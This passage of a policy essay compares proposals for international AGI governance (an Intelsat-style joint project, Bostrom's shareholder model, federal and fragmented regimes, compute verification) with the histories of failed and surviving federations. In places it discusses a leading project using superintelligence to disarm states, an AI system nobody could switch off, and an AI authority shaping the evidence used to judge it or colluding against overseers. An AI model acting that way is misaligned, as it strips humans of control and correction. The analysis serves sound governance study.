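MacAskill would make the arrangement temporary because he thinks people will design a better one with more thought and the help of AGI. Members would have five years from the arrival of AGI to replace the arrangement, and an expert committee would decide whether AGI had arrived if they disagreed. The draft treaty has no rule about who appoints this committee or what happens if members miss the deadline.

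MacAskill thinks the United States might join because its partners would share the cost and guarantee its supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold the machines that make chips, or to sell them to China. He concedes such threats seem unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they come to believe AGI is close.

He is sure that many of the plan's details are wrong, and Forethought published it as work in progress from research he does not intend to continue. He worries most that the arrangement would be very unusual, that its bureaucracy would make bad decisions, and that it could concentrate too much power.

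### Whether the first AGI project would govern the world

MacAskill and Rose Hadshar worry about concentrated power because they think the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. In a companion note from Forethought, they argue that the project's board would decide what its AI systems value and whom they obey. The systems would then speed up AI research, including work on their own successors, and might soon produce superintelligence. With superintelligence, the project could automate the economy, disarm other countries and stop any rival, and it would be free to choose whether to give power back.

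MacAskill and Hadshar's argument needs four things to be true. First, the project must control the AI it builds. They assume this is achievable, but the attack on Hugging Face shows that developers cannot yet rely on having such control. If the project lost control, people everywhere might lose the power to govern themselves, whatever the project's voting rules were.

Progress must also be very fast. If AI methods become three times as efficient each year, a project with a six-month lead has methods about 1.7 times as efficient as its rival's. If they improve 100,000-fold in a year, which MacAskill thinks possible, the same lead makes its methods more than 300 times as efficient. Shortages of chips and electricity, and the time needed to run experiments, could keep the gap closer to the lower figure. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that nobody knows how fast progress will be.

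The lead must then translate into power over states with nuclear weapons, which is probably the weakest step in the argument. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) takes up a related question. Suppose a country has 100 hidden missile launchers, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is only 37 per cent, and one surviving launcher could kill millions of people. Superintelligence might get round this, perhaps through sabotage or persuasion, but the method would have to work almost perfectly the first time.

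Finally, a project could become a world government only if nobody stopped it in time. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to become one, because its own government can take it over. The American order against Anthropic in June supports this view. According to War on the Rocks, the order came after a 24-hour scramble that began when Amazon researchers reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards. No higher authority can take over a government project, so other countries would have to stop it by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment. A joint project would protect its members from one another, but the rest of the world would find it harder to resist because many of those countries would already be members.

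If each of the four claims had a 50% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all four are true would be one in sixteen. Fast progress would make the last two more likely, so the actual probability could be higher. A risk of that size would justify strong safeguards on any AGI project. It is a weaker reason to create a joint project, because pooling the leading countries' chips and money would make a decisive lead more likely. MacAskill and Hadshar offer the argument as only one consideration among many.

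### A company with shareholders everywhere

The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers to leave AGI to companies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he suggested that people, funds and governments worldwide should be able to buy shares in the companies that develop it, while the host country continues to regulate them. His proposal needs no new treaty and relies on company and property law that courts have applied for centuries.

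MacAskill and Hadshar reply that nobody has designed or tested corporate governance as a way to control political power. A chief executive with AGI might outwit or ignore the board. If the board kept control, the company's largest shareholders, a small part of humanity, would hold the power. Bostrom's plan would give foreigners a stake sooner than a treaty could, but in proportion to their wealth, so a farmer in Kenya would gain very little from the right to buy shares. The host government could also still seize the company.

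### Many authorities instead of one

Other writers would divide power over AI among several bodies with different members and tasks. One might set technical standards, another inspect data centres and a third share out the benefits of AI. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp argued in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) that a single body can be more efficient and carry more political weight, but is slow to create and hard to fix. They thought a badly designed central body might be worse than a fragmented system.

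*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) draws on American federalism to propose dividing power among people, states, companies and AI systems. It treats AI systems as a centre of power but does not claim that they are conscious. Its checks presuppose a liberal democracy with a market economy, so the plan does not cover China. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes adding a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of governments and AI companies. The assembly would give a voice to people whose governments do not speak for them, but governments would still need to carry out its decisions.

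Overlap between bodies makes people safer only if a developer needs approval from more than one of them. Suppose three bodies test a dangerous model and each independently has a one in five chance of missing the danger. If the developer needs all three approvals, the model gets through less than 1 per cent of the time. If it needs only one and can apply to all three, the model gets through 49 per cent of the time. Requiring every approval also blocks more safe models. If each body independently rejects one safe model in ten, the three together will block 27 per cent of safe models.

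### The powers compared

Most of the proposals give little detail about disputes and exit. For certification, inspection and limits on superintelligence, the last two columns of the table therefore show rules that founders could copy from the civil aviation convention, the nuclear agreements and the Chemical Weapons Convention, respectively. MacAskill's draft has no clause on disputes or exit, although Intelsat's 1971 treaty sent disputes to arbitration and let members withdraw.

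| Proposal | Power transferred | Enforcement | Disputes | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic authority of 1946 | Ownership of dangerous plants, control of mines | Punishment that no state could veto | Left for later talks | Left for later talks |
| UN panel and dialogue | None | None | Discussion | A state can stay away |
| Certification | Minimum standards, audits of regulators | Loss of trade in AI products and chips | The organisation's council, with a right of appeal | One year's notice |
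| Inspectorate | Entry to data centres | Referral to the Security Council | International Court of Justice | Three months' notice |
| Limits on superintelligence | Limits on training, chips and sometimes research | Chip controls, disruption of banned projects | Talks, or the International Court of Justice if both sides agree | 90 days' notice |
| Intelsat for AGI | Development of AGI, approval of large training runs | Loss of AI trade, kill switches, divided custody | No rule | No rule |
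| Bostrom's companies | None, but foreigners can buy shares | The host country's regulators | The host country's courts | Sale of shares |
| Overlapping authorities | Different powers to different bodies | Each body's own | Each body's own, with no common judge | A state can leave one and stay in others |

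## Where the American and European evidence carries over, and where it does not

People who want to govern AI through a federal division of powers cite the United States and the EU because both have lasted. They do not cite the Mali Federation, a union of Senegal and what is now Mali that became independent in June 1960 and broke up two months later. We cannot learn what makes a union last from the survivors alone, because the unions that failed may have had the same features.

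### The unions that failed

There are plenty of failures to study. Filippov, Ordeshook and Shvetsova (2004), in *Designing Federalism*, observe that federalism has not been "a notably successful governmental form", and that even the Americans settled the supremacy of federal law only through a civil war. A table in Adeney (2017), in *Does ethnofederalism explain the success of Indian federalism?*, lists 25 federations that failed after the Second World War, against 27 that existed in 2016. In 13 of the failures, territory broke away. In the other 12, the country became a unitary state, often after a military takeover. Federations have therefore died of too weak a centre and too strong a centre about equally often. (The count depends on what failure means. Adeney includes Malaysia, which lost Singapore in 1965 but is still a federation.)

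*Why Federations Fail* (1968), edited by the law professor Thomas Franck, compared four attempts at federation in former British colonies. East Africa never federated, the Central African and West Indian federations dissolved, and Malaysia expelled Singapore. Franck concluded that a common language or the hope of economic gain helps, but that a union also needs leaders who want it for its own sake.

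Birmingham (1968), in *Book Review. Why Federations Fail*, suspected that this was close to a tautology. He also thought Franck should have asked why states unite, since they normally stay independent. In his view, a government joins only if its own country gains, whatever the gain to the union as a whole. Nyasaland, now Malawi, was the poor member of the Central African Federation. Its money economy grew by 58 per cent in the three years before the union and by 35 per cent from 1954 to 1957, while growth in white-ruled Southern Rhodesia rose from 37 to 47 per cent. The federation gave Africans, who numbered over six million, six of the 35 seats in its assembly.

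A study of four failures has the same flaw as a study of two survivors, since each covers only one outcome. In *Political Stability in Federal Governments*, Lemco (1991) used a much larger sample to test whether stability was related to party systems, political freedom, regional divisions and economic change. Stoda (2007), in *A Federalist Peace Theory, 1946-1992*, puts that sample at 44 federations. Other scholars cite Lemco for the idea that federations with more members are more stable.

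*Divided We Stand*, by the American political scientist Henry Hale, made that idea more precise. Hale examined 27 federations since 1945 in which at least one region belonged to a particular ethnic group. Fourteen had a dominant region, meaning one with most of the population or a share at least 20 percentage points above the next largest. Seven of those 14 broke up or collapsed into civil war, and none of the other 13 did. If the seven collapses had occurred at random among the 27 federations, the chance of all seven being in federations with a dominant region would be about 0.4 per cent.

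Hale gives three reasons why a dominant region endangers a federation. Its government can rival the centre for control of the whole country. Smaller members doubt the centre's promises because the dominant region can force the centre to break them. The dominant region's people can also easily imagine doing without the rest of the country. Hale's cases are not fully independent, since Nigeria appears several times and three communist federations fell together. But the pattern has held up since he published in 2004. Serbia and Montenegro, which he counted as a fragile survivor with a dominant region, separated in 2006.

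Founders may also choose federalism because their country is already close to breaking up. Anderson (2016), in *Ethnofederalism and the Management of Ethnic Conflict*, finds that ethnic federations have mostly failed where no other arrangement could plausibly have worked. If so, a high failure rate reflects the condition of the countries that chose federalism as much as the effects of federalism itself.

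### The West Indies, Yugoslavia and Russia

Ten British colonies formed the West Indies Federation in 1958. Jamaica had more than half of the population but only 17 of the 45 seats in the federal house. The federal government could not tax incomes for its first five years and relied largely on payments from the islands. In 1961 it said that an income tax should wait, to avoid harming the islands' economies. That September, 54 per cent of Jamaican voters chose to leave. Eric Williams, the premier of Trinidad, remarked that one from ten leaves nought, and the federation ended in May 1962. The historian Jason Parker counts a dozen federations that were proposed or attempted in the decolonising world after 1945, almost none of which lasted ten years. He thinks the Cold War had little to do with their failure.

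Yugoslavia lasted much longer because a single party ran it. Each of its six republics had its own government, cultural institutions and communist party, as the Wilson Center's *One Hypothesis on the Different Outcomes of Soviet and Yugoslav State Collapse* notes, but Josip Broz Tito and the national party kept them under control. Tito died in 1980, and the national party fell apart in January 1990. By then Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, controlled four of the eight votes in the country's collective presidency. Serbia was also the largest republic, with 42 per cent of the population, against 20 per cent for Croatia, the next largest. In May 1991 Milošević's side blocked a Croat from chairing the presidency when his turn came. Croatia and Slovenia declared independence the next month, and the wars that followed killed more than 100,000 people.

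Russia, by contrast, became more centralised. In the 1990s its regions kept much of their tax revenue, ignored federal laws they disliked and signed separate treaties with Moscow. Many observers expected the country to break up as the Soviet Union had. One reason it did not, according to Kempton, is that Russians made up more than 83 per cent of its people but only half of the Soviet Union's. From 2000 President Vladimir Putin put envoys over the regions, removed governors from the upper house of parliament and gained the power to dismiss them. After terrorists seized a school in Beslan in 2004, he abolished elections for governor. Elections returned in 2012, under rules that let the authorities exclude serious opponents.

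Hale counts Russia among the survivors because the country survived, although its division of powers did not. This difference is essential for a world body, because an authority that absorbed its members would also look stable.

### What the survivors had

Both unions formed partly out of fear of outsiders. In the 1780s Britain still held forts on American soil, and Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to American boats. In the 1950s Soviet armies were stationed in East Germany. American troops faced them, so western Europeans could pool coal, steel and trade while leaving their defence to NATO. A world body for AI would have no outsiders to fear, because the countries able to build the most dangerous systems would have to be its members. The threat of an AI system escaping human control might unite them instead, but governments would have to take that threat seriously before the worst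 harm was done. Fear of the atomic bomb was widespread in 1946, yet governments did not agree on a common authority to control it.

The role of shared identity is harder to judge. In Federalist 2, John Jay called the Americans "one united people", ignoring the enslaved, the Native nations and the German speakers of Pennsylvania, and by 1861 eleven states had rejected that identity and seceded. The EU has managed with a weak common identity because a shared market requires little sacrifice, but its members have found it much harder to share soldiers or debts. A world body could probably inspect data centres without people feeling any loyalty to humanity as a whole, but it would need a good deal of that loyalty if it asked one country to give up a military advantage for the sake of the others.

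The EU relied on its members being democracies in two ways that no treaty could have replaced. Independent national judges enforced European law against their own governments, and voters in Poland and Hungary removed governments that had defied it. China's courts answer to the Communist Party, and its voters cannot replace its leaders. An importer like Van Gend en Loos could not expect to win a suit in a Chinese court against the Chinese state for breaking an AI treaty. A world body would therefore lose the EU's easiest method of enforcement, lawsuits in national courts, in one of the two countries where it would most need it.

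The balance among members is even less favourable. Virginia had about 19 per cent of the American population in 1790, and Germany has 18 per cent of the EU's today. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the machines they surveyed and China had 15 per cent. By Hale's measure, which he designed for populations, the United States would far exceed the threshold for a dominant region.

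A large member does not always destroy a union. Prussia had about three fifths of the people in the German Empire, which lasted from 1871 until its defeat in 1918. The union held because Prussia ran it, with the Prussian king also serving as emperor. If China caught up, the world body would depend on two members instead of one. *When have dyadic federations succeeded and when have they failed*, a study of federations with two main communities, finds that they are likely to fail when the two are clearly separated geographically and unequal in wealth, and no national parties or proportional elections tie them together. The failures came at the very beginning, and federations that survived the start tended to last. A world body would have the same geographic separation and no such parties.

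Both unions also grew slowly. European governments began with coal and steel in 1951, finished their customs union in 1968 and introduced the euro in 1999, so they could see how each step had gone before taking the next. A world body could start the same way, with incident reports and common tests, but it might not have half a century to acquire the most important powers.

### How well inspectors could see

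In the game-theory models, a centre can stay weak if it can easily see who is complying. Today that condition holds for very large AI sites. Pilz and colleagues report that Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, held 200,000 chips by March 2025 and needed about 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 homes. Its owners could not have hidden the power lines and cooling equipment from a satellite.

Most of the world's AI computing is less conspicuous. The same survey covered 500 machines identified from public sources, which had only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing power. Chips can also go missing. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nuclear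 inspectors, by comparison, try to detect the loss of eight kilograms of plutonium.

Even if inspectors found every chip, they would still have to learn what each one was computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. It concluded that states could eventually verify rules on AI work involving thousands of chips, but that much of the technology did not exist yet or had not been tested against determined cheating.

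The inspectors' work gets harder each year, because developers need less computing to reach the same capability. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the requirement halves about every eight months, or falls almost threefold each year. The table applies a threefold annual fall to a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. A run of that size would take about 27,000 chips of the 2023 generation three and a half months.

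| Years later | Chips for the same capability | Electricity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27,000 | 38 megawatts |
| 1 | 9,000 | 13 megawatts |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts |
| 5 | 110 | 0.16 megawatts |

The first project uses as much power as a town of 30,000 homes, and the last would fit in the back of a warehouse. The estimate behind the table is rough, because Ho and colleagues thought the halving time could be from five to 14 months, which would put the last row between seven and 1,400 chips. Better chips would shrink the project further.

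Suppose inspectors would catch half of all secret projects of the first size but only one in 20 of the last. The penalty needed to deter cheating would then rise from twice the gain from cheating to 20 times the gain. A state that expected a secret system to give it a decisive military lead might not fear any penalty that large.

The members could respond by lowering the threshold every year. After five years the rule would cover many universities and small firms, and inspectors would need to enter thousands of buildings. The members could also restrict research into more efficient methods, as the draft treaty against superintelligence does. Both responses preserve the rule by giving the centre much more power over ordinary people. Controlling new chips at the factory would intrude less, since one Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced ones and one Dutch company makes the machines that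 etch their finest patterns. But factory controls would not cover the millions of chips already sold.

The leading developers will still need huge clusters to surpass existing systems, so inspection can work for the newest capabilities but fail for older ones. If 1,000 chips are few enough to hide, the table implies that a hidden project could build a given system about three years after a visible one first could. Treaty members could use those years to prepare defences, but the treaty should not promise to keep everyone from ever having the system.

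### Rules that take years

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses two rounds of trade talks to show how much negotiations slow down as more countries join. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 per cent. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 per cent. If AI methods become three times as efficient each year, a limit on computing written on the first day of negotiations would be too high by a factor of about two after eight months and about 4,000 after 91 months.

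American and European law has usually moved at the slower of these speeds. The Supreme Court let the commerce power expand in 1942 and did not identify its outer limit until 1995. The Court of Justice declared the primacy of European law in 1964 and was still disputing it with Poland's Constitutional Tribunal in 2025. Both unions could move slowly because most mistakes about trade can be corrected later. The Americans lived under the Articles of Confederation for eight years, saw that they did not work and replaced them. The EU gave its central bank the power to supervise large banks only after national supervisors had failed.

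The American compromise with slavery was a mistake that lasted three quarters of a century, because the people who gained from it had enough votes to protect it and enslaved people had none. An AI treaty that left too much power with the first country to build AGI could last in the same way. If the treaty's failure led to an AI system that nobody could switch off, there might be no chance to hold a second convention and correct it.

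Governments can act fast when they agree. In 1971, the American states took 100 days to ratify the amendment that lowered the voting age to 18. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has a more useful procedure. Its members can tighten limits on gases already on its list by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and poor countries, and the change binds all members without new ratifications. A world body could adjust a computing threshold the same way.

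Letting an international body change a threshold quickly weakens the rule of conferral. The threshold decides whom the centre may inspect, so a body that can move it can widen its own powers. The ozone treaty limits this risk by allowing quick votes only on listed gases, while adding a new gas requires an amendment that each country ratifies for itself. The equivalent for AI would be to let members change a threshold by quick vote but never add a new kind of power that way. Cihon and colleagues also suggest clauses that expire unless members renew them. Such clauses protect members from a centre that has grown too strong, but they also give each member a chance to leave just when its rivals are vulnerable.

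Emergency powers make the same problem more acute. When the American government forced Anthropic's two best models off the market in June 2026, the order lasted 19 days, less time than most appeals take. A world body would need to act as quickly against a dangerous system. The Roman republic limited emergency dictators to six months, and Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, gave up the post after 16 days. But it would be much harder to tell when an AI emergency had ended than it was for Roman citizens to see that an enemy army had gone.

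### A centre that no longer needs its members

Every government so far has needed many people to obey it. Georgia's election officials could refuse to change the 2020 result because only they could do the job. Madison counted on half a million militiamen to oppose a federal army of 30,000. In the formal model, the states restrain the centre by threatening that they will all stop paying at the same time.

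Advanced AI could remove each of these restraints. A centre with AI inspectors, analysts and weapons would need fewer officials who might refuse an order. If it also owned AI systems that earned its income, it would lose nothing if members refused to pay, and it would no longer have a selfish reason to return anything to them. Leaving would not protect members either if the centre could pursue them into their own territory.

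How serious this is depends on what the members hand over. An inspectorate that owns no advanced models would not have this advantage, but a joint AGI project would have it in full. The remedy that fits federal experience is to give the members' governments, and the courts and journalists who watch them, AI systems as capable as the centre's. That restores the balance between the members and the centre but also spreads dangerous technology more widely.

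The problem changes if an AI system holds the authority. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed, without needing to say so, that rulers and ruled have roughly similar abilities. He imagines a superintelligent system with a narrow constitutional task, such as checking compliance with a treaty, and assumes that it tries to do its job. Human institutions can suspend the system, must renew its mandate regularly and keep every power they have not given it. Formally, this is a federal division of powers.

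Rost then asks six questions about it, on legitimacy, accountability, correction, domination, subsidiarity and resilience. He finds failures in four that no choice of machine would cure:

- Citizens could not judge the system's reasons, so they could not accept them as a justification.
- The system would always be able to interfere with people arbitrarily, whether or not it ever did.
- Its limited task would keep growing.
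- Everything would depend on a single system.

He thinks better institutions might solve the last two. The first two, in his view, need political theory that nobody has written yet.

His account of how the task would grow closely fits the earlier history of the commerce power and Article 114. Legislatures might hand over new subjects one at a time because the system had done well with the old ones. In a crisis, the system might exceed its powers successfully, and governments would approve afterwards. Because problems overlap, it could always connect its own subject with another. Subsidiarity would not stop this growth, because no member government could ever do the job well enough compared with a superintelligence.

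Rost also explains why adding more checks might not help. A central bank may keep its reasoning obscure, but legislators can still question and replace its governor, so each check can work when another fails. Every check on a superintelligent authority depends on people being able to tell whether it has done well, so if they lose that ability, all the checks fail together. Bednar argued for several overlapping safeguards on the assumption that they fail at different times.

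One objection is that Rost judged the system by standards made for human beings, which it was bound to fail. Rost answers that the same six questions give mixed results for existing institutions such as central banks and the European Commission. A better objection is that people often check work they could not have done. A simple program can verify a mathematical proof that no reader can follow, and a patient can compare two surgeons' records without knowing how to operate. Rost accepts that track records can justify authority when the gap is moderate, but doubts that they can for a system able to shape the figures people use to judge it. He also admits that several systems checking one another might change his results, though only if they did not make the same mistakes or cooperate against their overseers.

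His case is extreme, and none of the proposed inspectorates or certification schemes would put an AI in charge. But an inspectorate might come to rely on AI to read the logs of thousands of data centres, and its human governors might approve findings they could not check. The AI would then in effect make the decisions, even though the formal division of powers remained intact.

### Why the analogy can still help

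A defender of the analogy can accept all of this, because the American and European record, together with the failed unions, still shows where a common authority tends to fail. The requisitions of the 1780s are a reason to ask how a world body would collect its money, and Luxembourg's vote in 1958 is a reason to test a voting scheme before signing it. Without such a test, it is easy to miss that the draft treaty for an AGI project could let the United States decide everything alone.

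Each part of a union can also carry over without the others. The EU's double-majority rule needs only a list of states and their populations, so it would work as well with China as without it. A world body could supervise AI companies as the European Central Bank supervises large banks, if members required companies to hold a licence to buy chips. Direct effect needs independent judges, so it would work in Canada but not in China. For each part, founders can ask what made it work and whether they will have the same conditions.

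This is a more modest use of history than most advocates make. We cannot use it to predict that a world body would last, because nobody has tried to combine these parts among rival nuclear powers. The parts may also have depended on one another. European governments might never have accepted majority votes on trade if they had not kept their vetoes on foreign policy, and they might never have accepted the Court of Justice if they had not cared about obeying courts.

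### Single-purpose bodies and loose networks

On the rival view, a union of any kind is the wrong place to start. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members, including the United States, China and Russia. They share no identity, many are dictatorships, and no outside enemy united them. Their agency in The Hague inspects chemical plants and had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile by July 2023. Because the agency does only one job, its members do not have to agree on much else.

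The agency has also shown the limits of this model. Syria joined in 2013, kept part of its arsenal secret and used sarin again in 2017. No member has ever used its right to demand a surprise inspection of another. The great powers gave up chemical weapons after deciding that the weapons had little military use, but they now think AI has considerable military use.

Cihon and colleagues base their case for a central AI body on examples from other fields. The World Trade Organization is so influential that the drafters of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. A single body also saves poor countries the cost of sending delegates to dozens of meetings. Separate bodies can undermine each other's goals. For example, the Montreal Protocol long encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons because they do not deplete the ozone layer, although they warm the climate.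 Its members took about three decades to agree to phase them down.

A single central body would give lobbyists only one institution to capture, and its public failure could discredit better plans for years. It would also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. The Paris climate agreement has few binding duties partly because its negotiators wanted the American president to be able to join without Senate approval. Separate treaties would let a great power accept some limits and refuse others, so a government that rejected inspections of its laboratories might still agree to common tests for military AI.

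In 2020, Cihon and colleagues expected the fragmented system to continue and advised governments to watch whether its parts were starting to work together. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick argued in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments should plan for a set of linked institutions, because no single institution could do everything AI governance requires. Huw Roberts and colleagues, in *Global AI Governance* (2024), preferred strengthening and coordinating existing bodies because rivalry between the great powers would block a powerful new one.

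The advice to keep regulators separate suits most uses of AI. Aviation regulators know more about autopilots than a world AI agency would, and if one regulator makes a mistake, the others can still do their work. The advice suits the most dangerous systems less well, because a developer that can choose among several weak regulators will pick the weakest, and the harm from one such system could reach every country. Even if the bodies are separate, at least one of them will still need power. If the great powers will not let a central body enter their data centres, they have no obvious reason to admit a small, specialised inspectorate, unless its narrow remit convinces them that it will look at nothing else.
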